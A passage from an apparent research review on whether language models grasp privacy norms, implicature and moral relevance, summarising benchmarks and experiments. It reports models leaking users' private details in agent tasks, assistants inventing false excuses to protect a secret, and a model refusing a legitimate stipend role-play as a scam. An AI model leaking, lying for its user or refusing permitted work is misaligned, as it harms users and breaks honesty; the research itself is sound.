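| ChatGPT-3.5 | 64.1% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 21.3% |

The model with the worst answers leaked least, partly because it was less helpful and sometimes put off sending anything. Even so, the models' answers were evidently a poor predictor of what they would write. Adding an instruction to protect privacy lowered GPT-4's leak rate only to 24.5%.

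The gap is real, but the scores in the middle column overstate the models' understanding of the norm. The correct answer was "no" in all 493 cases, as it was for all of ConfAIde's yes-or-no questions. A model that answered "no" whenever it was asked about sharing would have scored 100%, much as LLaMA2-70B did well on the faux pas test by nearly always giving the same answer. A test of whether a model understands when sharing is wrong also needs cases where sharing is acceptable.

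### Training models to hold back

All these models have since been replaced, and researchers have tried to close the gap. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, tried two methods. One is a prompt that makes the model go through each piece of information before writing and decide whether sharing it is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. The other is further training on about 600 invented tasks, in which the model earns a reward for each message:

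reward = share of the required items included − share of the forbidden items included

Suppose the task is to book a restaurant for a private event. The restaurant needs the user's name, the date and the number of guests, but not the user's finances or medical history. A message that includes all three required items but also mentions the medical history scores 3/3 − 1/2 = 0.5. An empty message scores 0, so the model can't do well by sharing nothing.

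After training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, included everything required and nothing forbidden in 48.4% of new tasks, up from 29.7%. Training also helped on PrivacyLens, whose cases are longer and quite different from the training tasks, so the model must have learned more than a list of words to avoid. The share of its helpful replies there that leaked information fell from 52.4% to 45.7% with the prompt and to 33.9% with training.

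The prompt's effect on larger models is better evidence of the judgment-action gap, because those models got no extra training. Leaks on PrivacyLens fell from 30.4% to 23.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 37.3% to 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so both must have had some relevant knowledge that they weren't using. Making a model judge each item before it writes seems to be what helps, since telling GPT-4 to protect privacy had helped little and asking it to think step by step hadn't helped at all. However, this comparison is across different models, and the prompt also made some of them less helpful.

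### Bad company and follow-up questions

An assistant's messages may also depend on what others around it disclose. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) ran 2,533 agents, using GPT-5 and its two smaller versions, on a simulated forum for 25 simulated days. Each agent represented an invented person and had roughly a hundred private facts about that person. About 2% of the posts and replies leaked such facts. The next reply leaked 12.8% of the time after a reply that leaked, compared with 1.6% after one that didn't.

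Priyanshu and colleagues call this contagion and compare it to peer pressure, but the topic of the thread could explain much of the difference. Leak rates ranged from under 2% in technical communities to over 16% in the introductions community, where posters are supposed to talk about themselves, so two leaks in a row there may just be two introductions. The model that labelled the leaks was also given each post without the surrounding thread, so it could detect that a post revealed someone's job but not whether the setting called for that. The researchers accept that their rates are an upper bound.

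They also placed single agents on a frozen copy of the forum, in most cases with added posts that treated such disclosures as normal. An instruction not to reveal private information reduced GPT-5's leaking posts from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102. GPT-5-mini is from the same generation as GPT-5, but its count fell only from 2,889 to 2,194, so a newer model doesn't necessarily follow such an instruction much better.

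In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, draft messages for a user with something to hide, such as a job interview they need a day off for. Another model then played the recipient and asked two ordinary follow-up questions. When the first message had given a vague reason, these questions led to an increase of about 12 percentage points in the share of private facts that a reader could work out exactly. Tests that stop after one message, such as PrivacyLens, will miss these leaks.

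Inventing a different reason scored best under a formula that multiplies privacy by usefulness and gives no weight to honesty. Leaving the reason out protected the secret better in all seven models, but the invented reason scored higher because it satisfied the recipient more. Many people would think it worse to tell a manager a made-up story than to say "I need Thursday off". An assistant that uses this strategy follows the norm of privacy by breaking the norm of honesty, possibly without its user having chosen to lie.

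### Who is entitled to ask?

Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, included the cases that the earlier tests lacked, in which sharing is right. Two characters, both played by the same language model, chat online. One holds a private detail, such as a home address, and the other tries to get it. The address of someone shopping for a laptop illustrates the four situations:

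- **No need:** another shopper asks for the address while they compare laptops.
- **Role elsewhere:** the other shopper works for a courier firm, but nobody has ordered anything.
- **Wrong person:** the buyer has ordered a laptop, and someone from the shop's marketing team asks.
- **Right person:** the delivery team asks.

The table shows in how many of 27 conversations the holder gave the information away. Only in the last column was that appropriate.

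| Holder played by | No need | Role elsewhere | Wrong person | Right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 2 | 16 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 5 | 6 | 12 | 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8 | 6 | 18 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a sceptical character | 0 | 3 | 12 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a trusting character | 14 | 24 | 17 | 27 |

In the first four rows, the holders always told the right person, so they weren't just refusing everything. They had the most trouble when someone needed the information but the wrong person asked for it. This suggests that their decisions depended more on whether the request fitted the occasion than on who made it. Making the character sceptical made it more reluctant to disclose, but not much better at telling the right person from the wrong one. The change prevented four of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 16 disclosures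 to the wrong person but also led to five refusals to the right one.

Each column rests on only nine scenarios, run three times each, and the holders were role-playing. Ebead and colleagues want to simulate how people behave, including people who fall for scams, and a model that plays a convincing scam victim wouldn't necessarily give away its user's address. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to take part. It treated the scenarios as scams, even one in which a university employee needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend.

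### Ignorance or carelessness?

A model that states a norm and then breaks it may not have understood the norm, or it may have understood it and failed to apply it. Larger models probably often understand the norm but fail to apply it. Lan and colleagues' prompt removed between a quarter and a third of the leaks in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though a few lines can't teach a model much about privacy. Taarof scores also jumped when the same scenes were in Persian, because the models drew on knowledge they already had.

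But some of the errors were in the judgment itself, not in applying it. ChatGPT often lost track of who knew the secret, the block-builders misunderstood what was wrong with Lisa, and the simulated holders confused a real need with a right to ask. The nearly perfect answers on PrivacyLens don't rule out such errors, because the correct answer was always "no".

People also break norms they can state. Xiao and colleagues cite research showing that users often tell chatbots more than they need to, and a person who gossips can still know what a secret is. Leaks alone are therefore not enough to conclude that a model doesn't know the norm.

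We usually believe that a gossip understands the norm because of how he breaks it. He lowers his voice, makes the listener promise not to tell, and is embarrassed when it gets out. His lapses also have familiar causes, such as wanting to impress someone or to help. GPT-4's leaks in ConfAIde fit this pattern to some extent, since they were most common when the secret would help another person and least common when the speaker stood to gain money. It is harder to see a motive for an assistant to mention John's job search to his manager. The assistant probably mentioned it because it was in the calendar and looked relevant to the email.

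None of these studies has a human baseline for the action itself. The people in ConfAIde chose between two finished replies rather than writing their own. Nobody gave office workers the same calendars and inboxes as the models in PrivacyLens and counted how often their emails leaked, so we don't know whether GPT-4's 26% leak rate is higher than people's.

None of the studies observed an assistant working for real people. The inboxes, forums and secrets are all invented, and Shao and colleagues deliberately built cases likely to cause leaks, so 26% is not an estimate of how often GPT-4 leaked information in everyday use. A study of real workplaces could ask people whether they minded having their information shared. They might not mind some of what these tests count as leaks, and they might object to things the tests don't cover.

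## Experiments built to tell competence from imitation

A model that gives the right answer may have reasoned about the case or merely reproduced the kind of reasoning people write about such cases. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these apart the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). More test questions of the usual kind wouldn't solve it. Some researchers have instead changed the prompt, the way a scenario presents its facts, or the model's training, and others have examined the model's internals. The results are less decisive than they appear from the headline numbers, often because an experiment changed several things at once.

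### What a better test would look like

Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, "You can perform well but not understand." He accepts that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of a newspaper's ethics columnist, but that is evidence of performance.

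The paper calls for adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. An adversarial test uses new questions on which following the familiar pattern gives the wrong answer. One example is a case of artificial insemination with tangled family relations, which a careless judge might mistake for incest.

A confirmatory test looks for positive signs of competence. One way to find them is to change a single feature of a case and check whether the model still judges it correctly. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but fine when planning a surprise party, so a competent model should change its verdict when the party is added. Moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should leave the verdict the same. Both checks are needed because a model that never changed its verdict would pass the weekday check.

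Most of this also applies to implied meaning and social norms, where context matters just as much. DRInQ already varied the scene while keeping the speaker's words the same. Haas and colleagues also stress that morality differs between cultures, and etiquette differs at least as much.

A majority can be wrong about a moral question, so predicting its verdict isn't the same as judging well. But whether slurping soup is rude depends largely on what the people at the table think. Predicting people's judgments is therefore part of competence with manners and hints, and experiments still have to show that the model tracks what those judgments depend on.

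### "Stopped the car" and "caused the car to stop"

"Larry stopped the car" suggests that he used the brake, while "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests a more unusual method, such as throwing an obstacle into the road. The second suggestion is a manner implicature, which arises because the speaker chose a roundabout wording over a simpler one.

Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*, tested this with 188 pairs of sentences. The first sentence in a pair might be "The chef melted the butter" or "The chef caused the butter to melt." The second says the chef did this either in a normal, direct way or in an unusual or indirect one. The model has to label the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither ("neutral"). The expected answer is that "melted" implies the normal way and contradicts the unusual one,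 and that "caused to melt" does the reverse.

Three older models trained for this kind of labelling, DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BART, got at most five pairs right. The researchers then gave the pairs to Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, whose version they don't specify, with three different prompts:

| What the prompt added to the labelling task | Expected answers out of 188 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| An instruction to reason about what a speaker would typically imply by the wording | 41 (21.8%) |
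| An explanation of the rule, with the two Larry sentences as examples | 188 (100%) |

Butnaru and colleagues suggest that the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it by default. One could also argue that the 0% was not a failure, because Gemini answered "neutral" every time and implicatures can be cancelled. Strictly speaking, "The chef caused the butter to melt" leaves open how he did it.

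The human evidence also makes "neutral" reasonable, because the longer "caused to" wording is a clue that the event was indirect but hardly contradicts the normal way of melting butter. The expected answers come from linguistic theory, and nobody checked them with human annotators. The paper relies instead on experiments from 2003 in which people chose descriptions of events. They chose the "caused to" form for about 85% of indirect events and about 38% of direct ones. If both kinds of event were equally common, the probability that a listener who heard this form was hearing about an indirect event would be 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.38), or 69%. If direct events were four times as common, it would be only 36%.

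The 100% score is open to the same doubt. The third prompt states the rule and applies it to Larry, whose sentences also appear in four of the 188 test items. A program could then get every item right just by checking whether the first sentence contains "caused" and the second contains "unusual". The researchers found that Gemini discussed the particular verb and object in each item when explaining its answers. This shows that it wasn't repeating a template, but a model can discuss such details while applying a rule it has just read. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt makes it hard to separate what the model already knew from what it was told.

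The middle result is the most informative because its prompt pointed to the speaker's choice of words without explaining what the choice meant. With that prompt, Gemini recovered some of the implications but seldom labelled anything a contradiction. It could be using the wording as weak evidence or barely detecting it.

Older models showed no such sensitivity. Cong (2024), in *Manner implicatures in large language models*, measured the probabilities that seven open models assigned to a direct and an indirect reading of sentences such as "The intruders caused the victims to die." For single sentences, the models gave the intended reading the higher probability in 45% to 52% of cases, which is about chance. When that sentence was paired with "The intruders killed the victims", which calls for the direct reading, the models got both right in at most 6% of such pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.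 The score was so low because most of the models favored the same reading whatever the sentence, which gets exactly one sentence right in every pair.

The prompt's wording mattered there too. On another set of sentences, such as "I had the ability to fix it", RoBERTa got both right in 21% of pairs when the text included the question "What does the speaker intend to convey?" and in 49% when it didn't. Results from one prompt are therefore poor evidence that a model has or lacks an ability. A better test would teach the rule with causes and then use a different construction, such as "I was not unaware of the problem."

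### Scenarios that point out what matters

Test scenarios usually leave out irrelevant details. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) object in *Discerning What Matters* that this largely spares the model from having to work out which facts matter. Someone who finds an injured person in the street notices the injury and ignores the day of the week. The objection also applies to tests of social norms. The phrase "laughing at a funeral" gives only the two relevant facts, but someone who arrives late in a quiet room first has to realise that it is a funeral.

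Kilov and colleagues gave people and six models the same five tasks for each scenario: identify the features that matter morally, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a judgment, and say what else one would need to know. The first experiment used scenarios from published research. The second used twelve new ones from an unpublished collection, after GPT-4o had removed morally loaded language. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs.

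The researchers turned these choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. If one respondent's score is β higher than another's, its answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β)). GPT-4o scored 0.33 above the public on identifying what matters in the published scenarios, so its answers should beat the public's 58% of the time. The table converts the other scores for this task in the same way and omits differences that were not statistically significant.

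| Answers by | Wins against the public, published scenarios | Wins against the public, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Professional philosophers | – | no clear difference |

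The models lost their lead over people, and three fell behind. Claude and Gemini also weighed the features of the new scenarios less well than people did. No model differed clearly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, so the weakness was mainly in noticing what matters. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning.

That may well be true, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. The second set of scenarios was new as well as less explicit, so models may have done better on the first because they had seen those stories in training. The raters were also mostly North American in the first experiment and mostly British in the second. The 2025 version of the paper lists deliberately including irrelevant information as one strategy for writing the new scenarios, but the published version drops it, which makes it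 harder to tell how much irrelevant information they contained. Showing models the same new stories with and without the important features highlighted would settle the question.

The human baseline was also demanding, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first, which gave the humans an advantage. The philosophers had the same advantage and still did no better than the public, so either their training doesn't help with everyday dilemmas or lay raters can't recognise when it does. The raters agreed with the majority about 73% of the time, compared with a little over 60% if groups of this size chose at random.

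All six models date from 2024 or early 2025. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that capable models now appear to have the moral perception earlier systems lacked, and suggests that readers test this by giving a model a real dilemma with reasoning switched on. Newer models may notice more, but a conversation can't solve the facsimile problem, because a good imitation would be just as impressive. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) proposes giving models unfiltered streams of information and assessing the quality and consistency of their reasoning.

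### A child's share of text

Large models are trained on so much text that it is hard to tell whether they inferred something or memorized it. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, limits training text to 10 or 100 million words to bring it closer to what a child encounters. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models trained within these limits, using material from a 1996 study of children.

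In that study, two puppets answered a question and the child pointed out the silly answer. For example, when asked "How do you prefer your tea?", one puppet said "With milk" and the other said "In a cup." Askari and colleagues used GPT-4 to expand the original 25 items to 2,250 and edited the results. A model got an item right if it assigned the sensible answer a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. They also tested OLMo-1B, a small open model trained on about 3 trillion word fragments.

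| | Informative enough | No needless detail | True | Relevant | Polite | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, 10 million words | 48% | 47% | 69% | 61% | 63% | 58% |
| Four models, 100 million words | 58% | 59% | 74% | 70% | 64% | 65% |
| OLMo-1B | 76% | 83% | 83% | 84% | 67% | 79% |
| Children aged 6 to 7 | 58% | 78% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Training on more text clearly helped models with relevance and with how much to say. A defender of the models could take this as evidence that they learn some of Grice's maxims by predicting text, since nobody taught them the maxims. The comparison with children is only rough, because only eight children took part and they heard only the original 25 items.

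Politeness scores hardly improved, although OLMo was trained on about 30,000 times as much text as the models in the second row. This may reflect the method more than the models. The children judged which answer was silly, whereas the test measures which answer the model assigns a higher probability. In one item, the answers to "Do you like my dress?" are "It's pretty" and "I hate it." People do say "I hate it," especially in fiction, so a model can give it a fairly high probability and still have learned that it is rude.

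A sceptic could explain the successes in a similar way: "I live on the moon" is an unlikely sentence whatever the question, so a model can reject it without any notion of truthfulness. Askari and colleagues accept that word frequency may influence the scores, and suggest that "in a cup" may score higher simply because it is common. Scoring the answers without their questions would show how much of the result comes from how likely the answers are on their own.

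### Teaching a model to think about hints

If models can learn to reason about implied meaning, training on one kind of hint should help with others. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained three small models from 2024 on indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. In one item, someone asks whether a part of New York is crowded and is told "It never sleeps." They trained one version of each model to give only the right label and another to write an explanation first. GPT-4o-mini had written the correct explanations.

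The paper reports that models trained on explanations beat those trained on labels by 16.1 points on types of task they weren't trained on. But label training often made the model worse, so the untrained model is a better point of comparison. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, the best of the three models, as F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and penalise both false alarms and misses.

| Test | Untrained | Labels only | With explanations |
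|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect answers, the trained task | 69.6 | 82.2 | 93.3 |
| Ruis and colleagues' implicatures | 61.4 | 59.7 | 76.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (three tests) | 59.0 | 57.3 | 62.3 |
| Presupposition, or what a sentence takes for granted | 17.4 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| What words like "that" refer to | 15.8 | 4.3 | 69.3 |

The gain in the third row is small, and it was under two points on the row's two tests that use figurative language. The presupposition F1 score more than doubled, but F1 can rise just because a model stops giving one answer nearly every time. Gemma's accuracy, averaged over the item types, rose only from 51% to 58%. The last row shows a large improvement, although some of it may come from learning how to answer such questions at all.

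The explanations don't always determine the answers either. GPT-4o-mini, which also judged Gemma's explanations, found that 29% of its wrong answers came with a correct explanation. In one case, a colleague is asked about big weekend plans and replies, "I have a number of things to do this weekend." The model explained that this suggests significant commitments, but then answered that it meant no.

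In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. Manner implicatures depend on this comparison. Each model first wrote its own practice questions and answered them with instructions to make the comparison. The researchers then trained it on the good answers without the instructions, so that it learned to compare unprompted, and rewarded it for further correct answers. A control version went through the same steps with only a general instruction to consider the implied meaning.

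The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025. The third test is about phrases such as "the White House announced", in which a building stands for the people in it.

| Test | Before | Trained without comparison | Trained with comparison | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' questions | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Ruis and colleagues' implicatures | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
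| One thing standing for another | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The full training added 5.5 points on average. Practice without the comparison accounts for 3 of those points, and the comparison for about 2.5. The percentages on the first test imply that it had 169 questions, so the comparison added only two correct answers there. Still, the full training produced the highest score on every test, and the training also helped two other families of models.

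A defender would stress that the practice questions didn't come from these tests, so the model must have learned something general. The result also counts against Butnaru and colleagues' strong claim that current systems have no mechanism for representing what a speaker could have said instead. A model can at least write out such alternatives, and its answers improve when it has learned to do so.

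A sceptic would reply that the model has learned a procedure that helps on one type of question. In the tested Qwen3 models, missed intentions fell from 40 to 22 and overly literal readings from 30 to 15 after training, but unsupported inferences did not decrease. Thinking of alternatives evidently isn't enough for a model to identify which of them the situation supports. Reading too much into a remark was also more typical of the newer models tested on DRInQ, so the training mostly corrects errors that were more typical of older ones.

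### Looking inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it recalculates in a series of steps called layers. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to detect a property of the text from these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. If the probe classifies new sentences correctly, the property corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists, and moving in that direction raises the total.

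Researchers can use probes to look for moral categories in the same way. To find unfairness, for example, they would collect sentences about unfair acts and about other wrongs, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. A high score would show that the model represents the two groups differently, but that could be because the unfair sentences contained words like "cheated" more often.

Butnaru and colleagues had a similar problem with their sentences about causes. They trained probes on DeBERTa to tell sentences like "The chef melted the butter" from ones like "The chef caused the butter to melt." In layers 4 to 11 of the model's 24, the probes were right every time. This looked like evidence that the model represented the distinction but failed to use it.

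The researchers then replaced "caused" with verbs such as "wanted" and "watched". "The chef watched the butter melt" has a similar structure but doesn't imply an indirect cause. Probes distinguished these sentences from the simple ones with 87.5% to 97.5% accuracy, so the original probes had probably detected mostly sentence structure. The control shows only that a probe could do nearly as well without information about causes, which DeBERTa may still represent.

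Their other check has a similar weakness. For each of 30 "caused to" sentences, they compared DeBERTa's numbers for the sentence with its numbers for a direct and an indirect description of the event. In 29 cases, the numbers were closer to those for the direct description, the opposite of what the implicature predicts. But in the paper's example, "Larry caused the car to stop" and the direct description, "Larry pressed the brake pedal firmly", both have six words, while the indirect description, about throwing an obstacle, has twelve. Length may explain some of the result, especially since all the similarities were around 0.999 out of 1.

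A probe can detect the right property even if the model doesn't use it, because the probe has its own weights and the model may never combine its numbers in that way. DeBERTa's numbers distinguished the two sentence types perfectly, yet it labelled all 188 pairs "neutral". To show that the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the numbers along it and see whether the answers change accordingly.

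Defenders of moral probes can argue that surface pattern matching wouldn't obviously produce a single direction for unfairness that works across unfamiliar topics and vocabulary. Their case would be fairly strong if shifting the model's activations along that direction also changed its verdicts about unfairness but not its verdicts about cruelty. A sceptic could still say that the direction represents what people call unfair, which a model might track without grasping what is wrong with unfairness, and probes can't settle that objection.

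### Had the models seen the questions?

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training text, makes imitation easier because the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. The implicature tests by Ruis and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues have been public since 2022, so newer models could well have been trained on them.

Sravanthi and colleagues built part of their training material from the questions in Ruis and colleagues' test, with new answers. When Park and colleagues applied this training to Qwen3-8B, its score on that test rose from 80.3% to 82.8%, while its score on Hu and colleagues' questions fell from 73.4% to 69.8%. Park and colleagues attribute the rise to the reused questions. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, but they are what we would expect if the model had become familiar with one test without getting better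 at understanding hints.

Sravanthi and colleagues' results suggest that the overlap explains only part of the gain. On new answers to Ruis and colleagues' questions, the untrained Gemma scored 76.4 and the one trained with explanations scored 93.5. When they trained it only on a different collection, it scored 89.4. About three quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on having seen the questions, and some of the remaining difference may be due to the smaller amount of training in that run.

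New questions reduce the chance that a model has memorised the answers, and GPT-4 did about as well on Strachan and colleagues' new items as on the published ones. But a new item can still follow a familiar pattern, and a model that has read many stories about tactless guests may recognise that pattern in another story. Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that are adversarial as well as new.

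Researchers can search a model's training text for copies only when that text is public, as it is for OLMo-1B and the BabyLM models. Outsiders don't know what text most commercial systems were trained on. Researchers can keep their questions private, as Kilov and colleagues did until they ran their second experiment, but then other researchers can't check the questions for mistakes.

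## Can thick understanding be learned from text? The competing arguments

People would disagree about what a good score means even if the test were perfect and no model could pass it by recalling old questions. Some researchers think text contains most of what there is to know about manners and morals, so a system that learns it well enough understands them. Others think a system with no social life can only repeat what it has read. They disagree mainly about whether experience supplies information that someone could write down or is a part of understanding that no description can replace.

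### Learning norms without living by them

Strimling and colleagues use their result on 555 everyday scenarios to argue against strong versions of embodied cognition, the theory that concepts depend on bodily experience. Strong versions hold that understanding social life requires direct experience of it. Language models have no such experience, yet four of them came closer to the average American rating than almost any participant did. Strimling and colleagues conclude that a sophisticated model of social norms can emerge from language alone. The result is compatible with moderate versions of the theory, which hold that people can learn about social life from other people's descriptions.

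Their opponents can accept the numbers and still reject the conclusion, since predicting an average isn't the same as understanding a norm. The phrase "language alone" also needs qualifying, because the training text was written by people who had ridden buses and sat through funerals. The result shows at most that a learner can rely on other people's experience instead of its own.

Strimling and colleagues also take the result to favour learning from patterns over learning from instruction and feedback. But etiquette guides are instruction, and developers train models on feedback in the form of people's ratings of their answers. The AI company Cohere (2026) offers some evidence for the pattern-learning view. It found that cultural material makes up a much larger share of the text used in the first stage of training than of the data used later, which leans towards mathematics and code. Models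 may therefore get most of their cultural knowledge from ordinary text, although a little feedback could still have a large effect. Testing a model on the 555 scenarios before and after the second stage would help to show how much the later training contributes.

Strimling and colleagues end the paper more cautiously than they begin it, suggesting that complete social understanding may also require experience, because the models made many of the same errors. Shared errors are weak evidence for this, since they could also come from gaps in the training text. GPT-5 also avoided the other models' mistake of underrating reading in church, though it had no more experience of church than they did.

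A better test would use norms that people seldom write about, such as how far away someone can be before holding the door for them becomes awkward. If models do as well on these as on well-documented norms, experience matters less than its defenders think. If they do worse, researchers could describe the missing norms in the prompt and test the models on new cases. Models that then did as well as people would have lacked only information, while continued failure would be much better evidence that experience supplies something more than information.

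### A whole society in text

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, go further and treat the lack of a body as an advantage. They hold that a concept consists of its relations to other things. The concept of fairness, for example, is everything that fairness means and everything that means fairness, including impartiality and the idea that effort deserves reward. A society builds up these relations through a long history of use and argument, and records them in its writing. They argue that a model trained on enough of that writing reproduces the relations, along with the disagreements, and so grasps morality "in concept". They call disembodiment "almost required" because one person's body and life give only one view of these relations.

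The conclusion depends heavily on how "concept" is defined. If a concept is only a set of relations, anything that can reproduce and use those relations has the concept. Someone who thinks that understanding unfairness includes being bothered by it will reject this definition, and the rest of the argument gives them no compelling reason to accept it.

The claim that text can stand for a whole society is easier to test. Pock and colleagues concede that it fails for cultures with strong oral traditions that are missing from the training data. Kommers and colleagues discuss the theorist Donna Haraway's opposing view that all knowledge is partial and depends on a particular body, place and history. Eriksson and colleagues' results from 90 societies fit her view better. When a prompt named no country, the models' answers were closest to the models' own estimates for the United States or Australia,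 so they seem to describe the norms of particular societies.

Pock and colleagues could reply that their claim concerns models before the second stage of training, which in their view "chisels away" existing moral systems. If they are right, the compression of cultural differences should be much weaker before that stage than after. If it is just as strong before, models probably never learned the variety from the text.

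Pock and colleagues make a more damaging concession in the paper's appendix, where they accept that models fail to settle on one context and so keep many possible meanings open at once. That may suit a historian of ideas, but Alan needs to know what Barb means today by "I have to work". Newer models do better than the concession implies. When some were asked what "Don't you feel cold?" meant in different scenes, they chose the right reading far more often than chance.

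### Describing a practice from outside

Kommers and colleagues argue that models can produce and process thick descriptions, but set aside whether models understand what they write. They say this ability would let large organisations take account of context they now miss. A music-streaming service, for instance, records which songs a listener skips, but not whether she is working or has friends round.

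The main proposal from Kommers and colleagues builds on qualitative coding, a standard method in social science. To study distress in social-media posts, for example, a researcher defines each sign of distress in detail and scores every post from 0 (not present) to 3 (highly present). Under the proposal, models would draft such a scheme for each new situation and apply it, while professional coders check a sample.

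Fluent writing doesn't show that a model interprets correctly, and Kommers and colleagues leave open whether models do. The evidence they cite is modest. Models can recognise some dog whistles, which are political phrases that sound innocent to most listeners but carry a harsher message for a few. Thick description requires much more, as their own example shows. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski explained why Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous waters in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. The objects stood for achievement and social standing. A model can explain this today because Malinowski published it, but to do his job it would have to explain a practice that nobody has written about.

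A fair test would therefore start with field notes from such a practice. A model, an ethnographer and a casual visitor would each write a description, and members of the community would look for mistakes without knowing who wrote each one. Because people can like a description for its style, researchers could also give each description to a different group of newcomers and see which group makes the fewest mistakes.

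Even an accurate description can lose its value when an organisation uses it. A scheme that ends in scores from 0 to 3 yields another metric, and Kommers and colleagues warn that their approach could make something narrow look deep.

### What benchmarks leave out

Many cultural tests treat a close match with survey data as the goal. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) defines cultural alignment as reproducing the distribution of values in a population. For example, about 8% of Danes oppose abortion, compared with close to 40% of Americans, so a model's answers for each country should reflect that difference.

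Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, object to this kind of approach. They argue that researchers sort people by fixed categories such as nationality and religion, list supposed cultural facts, and count a model as aligned if it resembles the list, without explaining why the list matters. They also regard culture as embodied knowledge, which is a problem for systems built mostly on language. The website of NUS, the Singapore university where they work, describes a gap "that purely data-driven approaches cannot bridge".

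They are right that matching a percentage can be shallow, since a model could report the Danish figure and know nothing about how Danes discuss abortion with their families. But failing such a test is still informative. None of the models in the 90-society study could predict how everyday norms differ between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and a system with a deep grasp of both countries would be unlikely to do so badly. Llama 3's further training on taarof also showed that data can narrow the gap, at least for customs with clear rules.

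A benchmark can also be less crude if cultural insiders help to build it. TaarofBench marks replies only as right or wrong, but its scoring still exposed some replies that sounded polite but broke Persian custom. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) recommends a similar compromise for images. It proposes simple measures for facts, such as whether a picture shows a landmark correctly, and recommends that researchers work with communities to develop methods for evaluating norms, social relations and power.

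Researchers could test the critique by choosing several models with equal benchmark scores and having members of a community talk to each at length and write up what they find. If the reports reveal serious misunderstandings in some models but not others, the benchmark misses important differences. If the models seem equally good, the benchmark is an adequate substitute for the interviews. The interviewers would have to work separately to show whether they agree independently, because opposite conclusions about the same model would cast doubt on the interpretive method too.

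### Talking to someone who wasn't there

Conversation also depends on shared assumptions that no survey records, which philosophers call common ground. For example, "We should go there" makes sense only if both people know which restaurant they have been discussing. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, argue that general-purpose assistants are bad at building common ground.

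They compare the problem to context collapse, in which separate audiences with different norms merge into one. The civil-rights activist Stokely Carmichael spoke differently to Black and White audiences until radio and television broadcast his speeches to both. He could no longer adapt to each, and he kept the style he had used with Black audiences.

Something similar can happen within one user's conversations. An assistant that remembers everything may answer a question about billing with advice about an earlier software fault, while one that remembers too little loses track of the conversation. Users also have to put into the prompt what a colleague would already know. Someone who asks for an email to their boss that is formal, but also casual because the two are close friends, leaves the model to guess how formal to be. Developers also train models to use the same helpful, honest and harmless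 manner on every occasion, whereas a professor can joke at a conference dinner and be formal in a lecture.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick are "inclined to think" that these limits are insurmountable in principle, though they allow that the limits might not be. Their arguments don't establish this. People face the same memory trade-off, and a system can improve by getting better at picking out what is relevant. A secretary on her first day wouldn't know how friendly the boss is either, but she could use that knowledge once she had it. Some of their examples are also too pessimistic. Common chatbots could already be sarcastic on request in 2025, although Sterken and Kirkpatrick say that this takes jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

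The position is stronger, however, on knowing when to ask. The secretary would probably ask about the boss, but none of the models in the block-building game worked out when a question was worth asking. The privacy tests also included leaks in which an assistant passed on information from one part of a user's life to someone in another, which looks much like context collapse.

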